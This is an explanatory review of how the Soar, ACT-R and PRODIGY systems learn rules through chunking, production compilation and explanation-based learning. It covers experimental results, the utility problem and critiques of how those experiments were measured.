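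Only the figure of 61 comes from actual runs; the others were worked out by hand. With this sharing, Soar needed only three carefully chosen problems to learn the complete table. The chunks also worked for other goal arrangements with the blank in the centre, because they tested whether a tile was in its proper place, not which number it had. Two more chunks handled goals with the blank elsewhere. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a single attempt produced eight chunks that covered all six of Korf's macros.

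However, Soar did not find all the Eight Puzzle solutions by itself. Some macros required searching at least eight moves deep, and Soar was too slow to do this. To produce the full table, a user told Soar which move to evaluate first at each choice, and Soar then confirmed by search that the move led to success. Soar was therefore like a system that can explain a teacher's solution to a problem it could not have solved itself. The experiment shows that chunking can generalize macro-operators well once a solution is available, but it is weaker evidence that Soar could acquire them unaided.

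The sharing also depended on how the programmers described the board, because a chunk can leave out a fact only if Soar's rules can reason without reading it. Laird and colleagues reported in 1987 that 112 chunks were necessary when the board was an array of tile numbers. In an array, a rule cannot find the tile next to the blank without also reading the tile's number and exact position, so those details end up in the chunk. When the description directly recorded which cells were neighbours and where each tile belonged, 61 chunks were enough.

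When Soar finished placing a tile, it could have learned a rule that applied the whole "place" operator at once, by creating a new board with the tile already in position. Such a rule is fine for a puzzle in working memory, but Laird and colleagues warned that with a physical puzzle it could lead to "illusions about having done something that was not actually done". So they turned off chunking for that part of the task and kept only the rules that selected moves.

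### How far the rules carried over

Results on larger tasks followed a similar pattern, though with less transfer between problems. R1-Soar reproduced part of R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. On one small order, the version with no knowledge of which steps to prefer took 1,731 decision cycles. With chunking on, it took 485, and when it repeated the order, it took 7. Ten search-control rules that a programmer added by hand reduced the original 1,731 cycles to 150. Chunking added 59 rules, more than the programmer's ten, because each was more specific than a rule a person would write.

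Steier and colleagues report little transfer between different orders. They saw somewhat more in Cypress-Soar, a program that designed sorting algorithms. Chunking reduced its decision cycles by almost 70 per cent within one run and by 90 to 97 per cent when it designed the same algorithm again, but by at most 20 per cent when it designed a different one. The largest savings in both systems thus came from repeating a task exactly. A program could also achieve these savings by simply storing the answer. All these figures count decisions, and the time each decision takes also depends on how much computation is needed to match the rules.

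The designers of R1-Soar found a partial explanation in their initial rules, many of which tested for a particular number where they could have compared two values. Chunking left numbers unchanged, so the chunks contained the same tests and did not apply when an order had different numbers.

### Explanation-based behavior summarization

The present algorithm, explanation-based behavior summarization, can replace numbers and names, as well as identifiers, with variables. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar manual, describes it in detail. The old algorithm recorded the facts that rules had tested. The new one keeps a behavior trace, which also records the variables and tests in the rules. If a rule requires x to be less than 7 and fires when x is 3, the old record would contain only the 3, while the behavior trace also contains the requirement.

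To determine which values can vary, Soar groups variables in the trace that refer to the same thing into sets called identities. Two variables share an identity if they have the same name within one rule, or if one rule used the first to put a value into working memory and another rule matched that value with the second. Having equal values is not enough. Suppose one rule in a substate looks up the heaviest block, another looks up the nearest, and both find B1. The old algorithm would replace both occurrences of B1 with one variable, so the chunk would fire only when the heaviest block was also the nearest. The new algorithm uses two variables unless the reasoning required the blocks to be the same.

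Some values must stay fixed in the chunk. If one rule copies a block's colour into the substate and another tests whether the copy is red, the chunk must require a red block. Soar therefore marks that identity as literal and keeps the original value. It does the same when one rule writes a fixed value and another matches it with a variable, because the variable could not have matched anything else in that chain of reasoning.

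Soar also uses identities to carry limits on a value into the chunk, which would be overgeneral without them. If the first rule copies a number and the second requires the copy to be less than 7, the test applies to something that existed only in the substate. Because the copy and the original share an identity, Soar attaches the test to the original number in the superstate. If one side of a comparison has become a fixed value, Soar can reverse the comparison, so that a requirement that 3 be greater than x becomes a requirement that x be less than 3.

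Soar assigns identities and records limits as the rules fire. When a result appears, it traces back through the firings, corrects the identities where needed and collects the conditions. It then merges conditions that must refer to the same fact, and orders the remaining conditions so that the Rete matcher stores fewer partial matches. If a condition isn't linked to a state in the rule, Soar adds the shortest chain of facts that links them. This can make the chunk slightly too specific, because the next situation may contain a different chain.

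### The subtraction agent

The manual compares the old and new algorithms on an agent that subtracts numbers column by column. One chunk from version 9.4 writes 3 as the answer for the current column when that column has 0 above 7 and borrowing has changed the top digit of the next column from 0 to 9 and the top digit of the column after that from 5 to 4. The chunk helps with 500 − 7 but not with 600 − 7 or 500 − 8.

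The corresponding chunk from version 9.6 requires only that the top digit be smaller than the bottom one, that the next top digit be less than 1, and that the one after it be at least 1. It then uses the agent's stored arithmetic facts to add 10 to the top digit and subtract the bottom digit. There are 45 pairs of digits in which the top one is smaller, and nine possible digits for the third column, so one new chunk covers 405 cases that would each have needed their own rule under the old algorithm. In total, the agent learned 1,263 rules like the first one under version 9.4 and 8 like the second under version 9.6.

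This success depends partly on the agent's use of stored facts such as 10 − 7 = 3, because a chunk can include the look-up among its conditions. If an intermediate rule had instead calculated the difference with a built-in function, Soar would have had to keep the specific numbers in the chunk. In the manual's example, one rule adds two numbers and another accepts the total only if it is less than 5. Soar's rule language does not allow a calculation inside a condition, so no single rule can express "the sum of x and y is less than 5". To remain correct, the chunk must apply only to the two numbers the agent added.

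The stacking rule that Mitchell and colleagues derived would have the same problem. If one Soar rule multiplied volume by density and another compared the product with 5, the chunk would apply only to objects with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1. Soar can generalize a calculation only if it takes place in the action of the rule that produces the final result.

The manual defines a chunk as correct if preventing it from firing would make the agent reach an impasse, repeat the same reasoning and arrive at exactly the same result. Laird writes that the new design ensures chunks are correct, although the manual lists several kinds of reasoning that still produce overgeneral or otherwise incorrect ones.

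### Learning without a decision to learn

Soar makes chunks automatically, without the agent deciding to. In the current version, it builds one as soon as a rule in a substate produces a result, even if the impasse is not yet over. Laird and colleagues contrasted this with deliberate learners such as Eurisko, which treat their own improvement as a problem to reason about. Soar needs to reason only about the task, and learning follows as a side effect. The disadvantage is that the process does not estimate whether a rule will fire often enough to make up for the time spent testing it. The time spent making the rule seems to be a smaller concern. Laird cites experiments by Assanie in which the analysis took much less time than the rules saved.

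One solution can produce several chunks. If the result of a substate contributes to a result further up the stack, Soar treats the first chunk as a rule that fired in the intermediate state, traces back through it, and builds a second chunk for the state above. An early alternative was to make chunks only at the bottom of the stack. When the agent met the problem again, those chunks removed the lowest impasses, and the next level up became the bottom. This approach tended to produce rules that the agent could use more often, because a chunk from higher in the stack summarizes more of the task and so is more specific.

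Soar makes no chunk for some results. It skips a rule it recognizes as a duplicate, and it makes no chunk if the reasoning used no facts from the superstate, since the rule would have no conditions. It also makes none if the reasoning relied on a random choice or on numeric preferences, because the agent might choose differently next time, while a chunk would always give the same answer.

Tambe and colleagues explain that chunking adds rules but never deletes, modifies or replaces them, and that the agent cannot examine its rules. The agent can only fire them when they match. If a chunk proposes a bad operator, the agent corrects for it by learning another rule that rejects the operator, since rejection overrides acceptance. In 1987, Soar's designers still listed recovery from overgeneral rules among the abilities it lacked. A developer can inspect the rules, and an optional tool called the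 explainer records how Soar formed them.

In 1985, Soar made chunks by default whenever a substate ended, but today chunking is off unless the user turns it on. They can also enable it only for selected states, or for all states except those they select. The Soar manual describes this selective control as an aid to debugging and practical development that is "not part of the theory of Soar".

Even with chunking off, Soar does a limited form of the same analysis. It must determine whether a result should disappear when the situation changes or persist as the effect of a selected operator, and that depends on which facts in the superstate the reasoning used. It therefore traces the result back to those facts and builds a temporary rule, called a justification, whose ordinary conditions contain the original values instead of variables. Soar deletes the justification as soon as those conditions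 no longer match, so the agent must reason through the same problem from the beginning if it comes up again.

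## ACT-R and the compilation of human skill

A Soar agent can use a new chunk within the task that produced it, but people usually need much more practice before a skill becomes fast. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) proposed that a person first learns a skill as a set of facts and works out step by step how to act on them. With practice, the person compiles the facts into productions that act directly. Anderson, a psychologist, built this theory into ACT-R's ancestor ACT, a production system meant to model human thought.

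### Starting from facts

ACT stores facts in long-term declarative memory and productions in long-term procedural memory. A fact affects behavior only when a production brings it into working memory and acts on it, so a beginner needs general productions that can follow almost any instruction.

Anderson worked this out in detail for geometry. Three high-school students read a textbook's short introduction to two-column proofs, in which every line has a reason beside it. The book listed the acceptable kinds of reason but gave no procedure for finding one, yet the students could start on the exercises immediately. Anderson wrote 21 general productions that treat the book's list as data and try each kind of reason in turn. These productions describe an ideal student, whereas two of the three students accepted a rule whenever its conclusion matched the line, without checking its conditions.

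He argued that it is safer to start with facts. Suppose a gullible child hears that whatever you want has already happened. If the child stores this as a fact, experience soon contradicts it and the child can mark it as false. If it became a production, that production would mark every goal as achieved, and the child would stop trying to do anything.

But interpreting facts is slow and fills working memory. Anderson recorded one student using the side-angle-side postulate, by which two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem, the student reread the postulate twice, lost track of what he had established, and matched the sides and angles one by one. On the fourth problem that needed the postulate, he picked out one pair of angles and immediately named side-angle-side as the point of the exercise.

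### Composition and proceduralization

Anderson explained the change by two processes, which he illustrated with dialling a telephone number. A beginner might use these productions:

- If the goal is to dial a number and its first digit is d, dial d.
- If the goal is to dial a number, you have just dialled d, and e comes after d, dial e.

Composition merges productions that fire in succession into a single production. For dialing a number, it produces the rule "If the goal is to dial a number, its first digit is d, and e comes after d, then dial d and then e." The new rule saves a step and still works for any number, but the person has to hold the number in working memory.

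Proceduralization removes the need to retrieve a fact by deleting the conditions that the fact had satisfied and putting its contents into the rule. If Mary's number is 432-2815, the rule becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." After more rounds of composition and proceduralization, a single rule dials all seven digits without retrieval, but it works only for calling Mary.

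The same account covers an experiment where people judge whether a letter belongs to a set they have memorized. They take longer when the set is larger, but the difference shrinks if they practise on the same set. In ACT, proceduralization produces a separate rule for each letter, such as "if the letter is A, answer yes", which can be applied without consulting the set. The original productions remain and race against the new ones, so the effect of set size fades gradually. This takes hundreds of trials, whereas Luchins's subjects settled into a habitual method after about half a dozen problems. Anderson inferred that composition works faster than proceduralization, which commits a person to a much narrower rule.

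Composition is limited because all of a rule's conditions must fit in working memory at once, so a rule that grows too large can never fire. Composition can also join unrelated steps. If a child hears the teacher's footsteps halfway through a sum, merging successive productions would produce a rule for adding that applies only when someone is walking down the aisle. Anderson therefore proposed merging only productions linked by a common goal, even if an unrelated one fires between them.

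Anderson also saw an advantage in compiling slowly. While pulling a lever is a separate step, other productions can check whether it is dangerous in the present situation, but they may have no chance to intervene once it is part of a fixed sequence. If the change is gradual, the person still partly monitors the sequence for a while and can correct it. He supported this only with the folk wisdom that learner pilots make most of their errors midway through training.

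### Production compilation

Anderson later abandoned the mechanism. Taatgen and Lee write in *Production Compilation* that it lacked empirical support and that the rules it learned could trap a model in an endless loop or make it stop too early. Its successor required a model to build a special structure before it could learn a production. *Proceduralization in ACT-R* objected that this implied people deliberately control which rules they acquire. In *Why do children learn to say "Broke"?*, Taatgen and Anderson (2002) used a new mechanism, production compilation, which combines composition and proceduralization in one automatic step.

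Compilation depends on how ACT-R handles memory. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) describes how productions can access only the contents of a few buffers, each of which holds one item. One production requests a fact, the fact arrives in a buffer, and another production uses it. Only one production fires at a time, and each firing usually takes 50 milliseconds.

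Production compilation can merge two productions that fire one after the other into a single rule. If the first requests a fact and the second uses it, the merged rule omits the request and the condition that matched the retrieved fact, and contains the fact's contents instead. Like each original production, the merged rule can make at most one retrieval. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, adds that the combined computation must be deterministic and that compilation cannot remove an interaction with the environment. For example, a model that no longer has to recall where to look must still look there.

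Taatgen and Lee show the effect of these limits with three productions that add three numbers. The first requests the sum of the first two numbers. The second receives that sum and requests the result of adding the third number to it. The third production receives this total and gives it as the answer. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, compilation can produce these rules:

- From the first and second productions: if the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, request the sum of 3 and the third number.
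- From the second and third: if the first two numbers add up to 3 and the third is 3, answer 6.
- From all three, after a further merger: if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, answer 6.

Repeated merging cannot produce a general rule for adding three numbers in one step, because such a rule would need two retrievals. Taatgen and Lee write that the older ACT mechanism and Soar could both learn such a rule, although people generally cannot add this way even after extensive practice. They expect people to learn common sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 as single steps, but not 9 + 3 + 4.

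A compiled rule is always more specific than the productions it is compiled from, but it can still be very general if they are. Taatgen and Anderson's model of the English past tense begins by forming past tenses by analogy. One production retrieves an example, such as "work, worked", and copies its ending. The next applies when the example's stem did not change, and copies the stem of the new verb. Compilation builds the contents of the retrieved example into a new rule, which adds "-ed" to any verb.

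### Why a new rule has to wait

ACT-R does not use a compiled rule as soon as it exists. When several productions match, it favours the one with the highest utility, a running estimate of how well each has paid off. Random noise occasionally lets a weaker one fire. As the course page *Introduction to ACT R* gives the current formula, a reward changes the utility U of every production that fired recently:

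U ← U + α(R − t − U)

Here R is the reward, t is the time in seconds between a production firing and the reward, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 by default according to the tutorial notes *Utility Learning* (2020). At that rate, each reward moves the production's utility a fifth of the way towards R − t. If the reward is always 11 and arrives one second after the production fires, its utility settles at 10.

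Laird explains that a compiled rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the same two productions fire in sequence and create the rule again. The standard software applies the same formula, with the first parent's utility in place of R − t. Suppose that the parent's utility is 10, that the new rule starts at 0, and that the noise gives a rule that is g points behind a chance of 1/(1 + eᵍ) of firing instead. The new rule then catches up as follows:

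| Times re-created | Utility of the new rule | Chance that it fires instead of its parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 25% |
| 15 | 9.6 | 41% |

Re-creating the new rule can never raise its utility above its parent's. To overtake the parent, the rule has to fire and earn rewards. If it saves half a second by skipping a retrieval, its rewards pull its utility towards 10.5. Starting from 8.9, it passes the parent's utility of 10 after six rewarded uses. It can also fall behind again, because a single use that ends in a reward of 0 lowers its utility from 10.5 to 8.3, making the parents the more likely choice.

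Long sequences take longer still, because only productions that fire can be merged. Merging pairs can reduce sixteen steps to eight, then four, two and one, but each generation of rules has to come into use before it can be merged into the next.

The 2002 model used an older formula for utility, which multiplied a production's chance of success by the value of the goal and subtracted the time it would take. A new rule started with a lower utility than the rules it was compiled from, but some extra noise, which faded over time, allowed it to be tried early on. Every 2,000 simulated seconds, the model was given two past tenses and produced one, without being corrected. The verbs came from a list of 478, in proportion to how often people use them. The "-ed" rule appeared in the second simulated month but didn't overtake the strategy of leaving the verb unchanged until around the fourth. From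 then on, the model tended to produce "breaked" when it could not retrieve "broke".

Taatgen and Anderson compared the model with records of two children, Adam and Sarah, who also began to make such errors after a period without them. But the children's errors increased more gradually than the model's and, unlike the model's, did not decline during the years the records covered.

### A test on air-traffic control

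Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on a more complicated task, a simplified simulation of air-traffic control. Players use four keys to bring planes from a queue into 12 holding positions on three levels, move them down, and land them on one of four runways. The wind, the state of the runway and the type of plane determine which landings are legal. Players gain 50 points for each landing, lose 10 for breaking a rule, and lose 100 if a plane runs out of fuel.

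The model began with the instructions stored as facts, along with general productions for following them. To find a plane to land, for example, it had to retrieve the instruction to look at the lowest holding level, retrieve the location of that level on the screen, and then move its eyes there. After practice, a single rule replaced these steps and moved the eyes to the bottom left of the screen when the model had to land a plane. Another learned rule pressed a key and moved the eyes to the wind display at the same time.

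The human data came from 65 undergraduates who played 18 ten-minute trials. Taatgen and Lee compared the first ten trials with the average of five runs of the model, and measured the fit by r², the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect score. The r² was 0.97 for the number of planes landed, 0.98 for the time per landing, 0.91 for the time to bring in a plane from the queue, and 0.87 for the times of individual keystrokes during a landing.

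Taatgen and Lee left all of ACT-R's numerical parameters at their default values, so this fit did not come from tuning them. The model also reproduced a change in strategy. At first it landed each plane before fetching another, but as it got faster it fetched planes more quickly than the runways cleared, and began to keep the lowest level full. Earlier research had found both strategies in people.

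But r² measures whether two curves rise and fall together, so a model can score well while being consistently too slow. This happened with planes from the queue, where participants were faster than the model after the first trial. The model was also much slower at moving planes between levels, because its instructions made it check the runways first. At the start it landed more planes than people did, because it already had the location of everything on the screen. The results show that production compilation can produce a realistic learning curve. They are weaker evidence that people learn this way, because another mechanism with a similar speed-up would fit about as well.

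Taatgen and Lee also describe how a model could compile a mistake. If it retrieves a memory of landing a DC-10 on the short runway, it may form the rule that DC-10s go on the short runway, which is legal only in some conditions. They attribute the mistake to the strategy of repeating past successes rather than to compilation. That fairly explains the first error, but compilation makes the error harder to correct. A model that still searched its memory might later find an experience that better matched the weather, but the compiled rule skips that search.

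### What people can still report

In a shorter article also titled *Production Compilation*, Taatgen writes that people can consciously inspect the facts in declarative memory but not their productions. He presents this as an assumption of ACT-R and gives no evidence for it there. If the assumption is right, people who act on a compiled rule can explain what they did only when they can still retrieve the facts behind it.

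Anderson gave examples in which those facts seem to have disappeared. Some people can no longer say a familiar telephone number and can recover it only by dialling. The geometry student stopped reciting the postulate after practising with it. Anderson argued that the compiled rule already contains what the student needs, so he no longer has to keep the postulate's wording in working memory.

The geometry example does not show that the student lost the ability to report what he knew. In the later problem, he still named the postulate and a relevant pair of angles. He left out the postulate's wording and the piece-by-piece matching, but the recording does not show that he could not have supplied them if asked. The experiments with memorized letters do not settle the matter either. They measure how long a decision takes, which can indicate whether people consult the memorized set but not whether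 they could recite it.

Anderson denied that making a production erases the fact it came from. He thought the few reported cases of lost telephone numbers were probably ordinary forgetting, after people stopped using the number as a fact. ACT-R can explain such forgetting because each fact has an activation that rises when a production retrieves it and decays with time, and a fact whose activation falls below a threshold cannot be retrieved. A compiled rule bypasses the retrieval, so the fact gets weaker while the skill stays strong. On this account, someone who dials Mary's number every day but never says it may lose the ability to say it, while someone who also tells it to friends should keep it. The telephone anecdotes are consistent with this prediction but do not test it.

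### Pairs of rules and whole substates

In Laird's comparison, ACT-R merges two productions at a time, whereas a Soar chunk can cover any number of rule firings in a substate. Soar can therefore compress in one step a line of reasoning that ACT-R would need several generations of rules to shorten.

The systems also differ in how they adopt a new rule. In ACT-R, the rule has to compete with the productions it came from, which still match in the same situations. A Soar chunk has no such competition, because it prevents the impasse that would start the old reasoning. ACT-R can therefore filter out rules that come from a passing coincidence, but it repeats reasoning it has already compiled. Laird reports that when he and his colleagues tried to model human learning closely in Soar, they had to change it so that it learned a rule several times before using it. This is evidence that people adopt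 rules gradually, but not that gradual adoption is a better design for an artificial agent.

In *Long-Term Symbolic Learning*, Kennedy and Trafton (2007) ran Soar and ACT-R on long series of one-move problems with three named blocks. Soar looked one move ahead and learned chunks that it could use immediately and that applied to any blocks in the right arrangement. ACT-R tried legal moves at random and stored each successful one as a fact. Later it compiled the retrieval of that fact into a production, which it had to create several times before the production could compete. Both systems eventually stopped learning. Both also took more computing time as they accumulated rules, although some ACT-R settings appeared to avoid this. A low utility can keep an ACT-R production from firing, but the system never deletes it.

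## PRODIGY and the discovery that learned rules can slow a system down

PRODIGY, a planner built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, deletes some of its learned rules, choosing which ones by estimating how much time each rule adds and saves. In *Integrating Planning and Learning*, Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) recall that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived PRODIGY as a testbed for studying how learning changes a planner's performance. Minton's 1988 thesis described its first learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, which uses explanation-based learning to make search-control rules. The fullest short account of the method and its results is Zito-Wolf's 1991 review of *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, the book version of the thesis.

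### Learning from the planner's own choices

Veloso and colleagues illustrate planning with a drill press. The goal is a hole in a metal part. A twist drill makes the hole, but a spot drill must first make a small spot to guide it, and the machine holds only one drill at a time. PRODIGY works backwards. It finds an operator that would achieve the goal, here drilling the hole, and treats the operator's unmet preconditions as new goals. Along the way it makes four kinds of decision:

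- which point in the search to continue from
- which goal to pursue there, such as making the spot or mounting the twist drill
- which operator to use for that goal
- which objects to use, such as one or the other of two twist drills

A control rule can select an option, reject it or prefer it to another. Each of these three kinds of rule can apply to four kinds of decision, which makes twelve types.

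PRODIGY/EBL learns these rules by explaining four kinds of event in its own search. Suppose that the workshop also has a punch, which makes holes without needing a spot. PRODIGY might then learn rules like these:

| Event | Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A choice led to a solution | Preference | Prefer the punch if the part is thin enough for it |
| A choice failed | Rejection | Reject drilling if the part has no spot and there is no spot drill |
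| A choice undid a goal already achieved | Preference | Make the spot before mounting the twist drill |
| Every choice except one failed | Selection | Select the punch if the part has no spot and there is no spot drill |

The third event is called goal interference. If PRODIGY mounts the twist drill first, it has to take that drill out again to fit the spot drill. The resulting rule is only a preference, because some interference is unavoidable and rejecting it outright could block the only solution.

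To explain a failure, PRODIGY needs a theory of both the domain (here, drilling) and the planner. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* (Minton and Carbonell, 1987) describes such a theory. It might include the principle that an operator fails if the planner cannot achieve one of its preconditions. PRODIGY starts from a general statement, such as "this operator fails", and narrows it to fit the example, using a procedure that Minton called explanation-based specialization. The procedure serves much the same purpose as goal regression, but makes it easier to see that the rule is a special case of the original statement and therefore correct.

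### When correct rules make a planner slower

A learned rule can be correct and still slow a planner down. In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram (1994) explain that planners that learn control rules are exposed to this utility problem because they test the rules at every step of the search.

Francis and Ram date the discovery of the utility problem to PRODIGY/EBL, but Holder's *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge* traces it to Morris, a program that Minton described in 1985. Morris learned macro-operators, and its performance eventually declined as it acquired more of them. Holder presents PRODIGY as Minton's solution to this problem.

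Minton measured a rule's value by its average net saving per test, leaving out the time already spent on making it:

utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average match cost

If a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test and saves 100 milliseconds of search each time it applies, it breaks even when it applies in 2 per cent of tests.

Minton proposed that a rule should count as operational only if its utility is positive. Restricting a rule to a list of permitted terms, as in the stacking example, cannot guarantee that the rule saves time, because that also depends on how long the rule takes to test and how often it applies.

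Francis and Ram worked out when a whole set of rules saves time. If the rules reduce a search from 1,000 states to 100, the planner avoids looking up operators in 900 states but has to test its rules in the other 100. It saves time only if testing the rules in one state takes less than nine times as long as looking up the operators there. If the rules halve the search, testing them must take less time than the look-up.

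Learned rules can save only a limited amount of time, because at best they lead the planner straight to the solution. But if the planner checks its rules one after another and keeps learning new ones, the time it spends checking them grows without limit. Francis and Ram conclude that such a planner will eventually become slower than it was before it learned anything, unless it needs only a limited set of rules. They found that programs that adapt stored solutions are more resistant to this problem, because they search their memory once per problem instead of once per state.

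Holder measured the decline in a simple planner that learned macro-operators. Its speed on test problems rose and then fell, ending at 67 per cent of its peak in a blocks domain and 76 per cent in a robot domain. Holder notes that these percentages could have dropped further if the planner had kept learning.

He found the same rise and fall in the accuracy of decision trees and neural networks, and called the pattern the general utility problem. In those systems the cause is overfitting, in which a program learns accidental features of its training examples. Control rules have a similar fault when they reflect oddities of the training problems and so rarely apply later. The comparison fits match cost less well, because an overfitted decision tree gives wrong answers, whereas a set of control rules can slow a planner down even if every rule is correct.

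### Keeping the cost down

*Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) describes three mechanisms PRODIGY uses to keep learned rules from slowing it down. It explains only some of its choices, simplifies the rules it makes, and deletes those that turn out to take more time than they save.

A finished search contains far more choices than PRODIGY could usefully explain, so a component called the observer picks out promising examples. It uses separate heuristics for each kind of event and skips an example if another already covers it.

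The rules derived from explanations are usually long. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986) warned that the method can produce complex expressions that take a lot of computation to use. PRODIGY therefore compresses each rule by partial evaluation and applying facts about the domain. For example, a rule might require that block x is on block y and that y is not clear. The second condition is redundant because a block with another on top of it is never clear, so removing it makes the rule faster to test without changing when it applies. PRODIGY also merges rules that reach the same conclusion, which can turn several specific rules into a more general one.

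After that, PRODIGY monitors each rule as it solves further problems. Gratch and DeJong (1992) write in *COMPOSER* that it measures the time spent testing the rule directly, but estimates the time saved from a single example and counts that same saving every time the rule applies. It deletes the rule if the total testing time exceeds the total estimated saving. If the rule with a 2-millisecond test and a 100-millisecond saving applied only 8 times in 500 tests, it would have taken 1,000 milliseconds to test and saved an estimated 800, so PRODIGY would delete it. Zito-Wolf reports that typically only about 20 per cent of the rules survive.

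### Results in three domains

Minton tested PRODIGY/EBL on stacking blocks, moving a robot and boxes between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. A program generated the problems at random, with settings that controlled their complexity. PRODIGY first learned from selected training problems. It then solved more problems without learning new rules, to measure the existing rules and delete the poor ones. Finally, it attempted test problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

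The learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. Minton also examined what compression and deletion contributed, and Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical. Compression relied on facts about each domain, so some of the speedup came from knowledge that a person had supplied for this purpose, though Zito-Wolf points out that Minton does not say in the book how much.

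PRODIGY/EBL also outperformed a system that learned macro-operators in two of the three domains. Minton took this as evidence that it is better to learn from chosen events than to store whole sequences of actions. Zito-Wolf was less convinced, because control rules reduce the options at each step while macro-operators reduce the number of steps, so a planner could benefit from both. A planner like PRODIGY also puts macro-operators at a disadvantage, because it has to represent them as a series of preferences and make a new decision after every step.

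Most of the useful control rules came from failures and goal interference, and few came from successes. This was surprising, because most earlier systems had learned from successes. But the comparison slightly favored failures, because PRODIGY could learn from a successful choice only if it had solved the whole problem, and it had more freedom to learn from failures. Zito-Wolf adds that the book does not report how many rules of each kind existed before the deletions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether successes produced worse rules or just fewer.

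### Problems with the measurements

Good control rules should eventually achieve more than a two- to threefold speedup. Rules that remove options at every step shrink long searches far more than short ones, so their advantage should grow quickly as problems get harder. Zito-Wolf found no clear sign of this growth in Minton's graphs, although some examples in the book show it. He could not tell whether the testing method, the presentation of the data or PRODIGY itself was responsible.

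Experiments of this kind are also sensitive to time limits. Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, discuss studies by Minton and others and use invented figures to show the danger. A planner attempts five problems, once without learning and once with it. If it runs out of time on a problem, the experimenter counts the time limit as its solution time. The totals are as follows:

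| Time limit per problem | Without learning | With learning | Apparent effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 s | 2.975 s | 19% slower |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.0 s | 3.476 s | 16% slower |
| 3 seconds | 4.5 s | 3.613 s | 20% faster |
| Long enough to solve everything | 7.5 s | 3.613 s | 52% faster |

The underlying behaviour is the same in every row. Without learning, the hardest problem takes 6 seconds, but a one-second limit counts it as 1 second. Comparing only the problems that both versions solve distorts the result further, because it excludes the hard problems on which learning helps most. With the one-second limit, this comparison makes the learning system look 62 per cent slower.

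Segre and colleagues also show that whether the same learned knowledge appears helpful or harmful can depend on how a program looks it up. With a two-second limit, the planner without learning takes 3.5 seconds in total. The learning version takes 3.613 seconds if look-up time grows in proportion to the number of stored items, but 2.82 seconds if look-up time stays constant.

Minton made his training problems gradually harder because PRODIGY derived its most useful rules from simple problems, while long or complicated ones led to rules that were too specific. Zito-Wolf objects that a system in ordinary use will not always meet easy examples first. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem*, add that if a rule's savings depend on how hard the problem is, savings measured on easy problems will give the wrong estimate for hard ones.

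Minton came to agree with part of this criticism. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, he and Oren Etzioni, another member of the PRODIGY group, argued that the learned rules often keep irrelevant features of the training examples because the method generalizes only one proof.

The most serious flaw in PRODIGY/EBL was that it ignored the effect of rules on one another when it credited them with savings. Suppose that two rules each take 2 milliseconds to test, and that both reject the same dead end, which comes up in 3 per cent of decisions and takes 100 milliseconds to explore. Either rule alone would save a net average of 1 millisecond per decision. Together they avoid an average of 3 milliseconds of exploration but take 4 milliseconds to test, so the planner loses 1 millisecond per decision. PRODIGY will still keep both rules if it credits each with the full 100 milliseconds.

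The opposite error can also occur, when ineffective rules take credit away from useful ones. Gratch and DeJong report that PRODIGY/EBL sometimes ended up with a set of rules that made it up to ten times slower than it was without them. Deleting rules with negative measured utility therefore reduced the problem but did not solve it.

### Recursive explanations and STATIC

In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) asked why explanation-based learning succeeds in some domains and fails in others. He concluded that PRODIGY/EBL depends on finding nonrecursive explanations. An explanation is recursive if it proves a statement by first proving another statement of the same kind.

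For example, to clear the bottom block of a tower, a planner must first remove the block above it, which requires clearing that block, and so on to the top. An explanation of how it cleared the bottom of a three-block tower includes each of these steps, so the resulting rule fits only towers of three blocks. Towers of four and five blocks need further rules with more conditions. Each rule takes longer to test than the last and applies to only one height, so its utility is likely to be low.

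Now suppose that the goals are to put A on B and B on C. If the planner puts A on B first, it has to remove A before it can move B. Explaining this problem requires only the fact that a block must be clear before it can move. The resulting rule is short: if the goals are x on y and y on z, put y on z first. This rule works for any three blocks, however many others are on the table, and a planner can apply it repeatedly to build a tower of any height.

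Zito-Wolf notes that this also explains Minton's surprising result that the best rules came from failures. Explanations of success tend to be recursive because they have to include the whole chain of steps that led to the goal, while explanations of failure tend not to be, because a single obstacle is enough to explain a failure. If so, the result is due to the structure of Minton's domains, and learning from success need not be worse in other domains.

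The theory also suggested that a program could find good rules without solving any problems. Etzioni's STATIC derives control rules by analysing the definitions of the operators. The block-ordering rule, for instance, follows from the preconditions and effects of moving a block, so a program can derive it without observing a planner make the mistake. In the 1990 experiments, STATIC matched PRODIGY/EBL in each of Minton's domains. Etzioni (1991) reported in *STATIC* that the program produced its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL in those domains, and that its rules gave up to three times the speedup.

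This casts doubt on the view that PRODIGY was learning from experience. In Minton's domains, the operator definitions already contained enough information to derive equally good rules, and training problems could make the rules worse by tying them to incidental details. But without training problems, STATIC has no way to predict which situations will be common, so it may produce rules for ones that hardly ever occur. A later PRODIGY module, described in *DYNAMIC*, uses training problems to find out where a rule is needed, but does not base its explanation on the details of the search that exposed the need.

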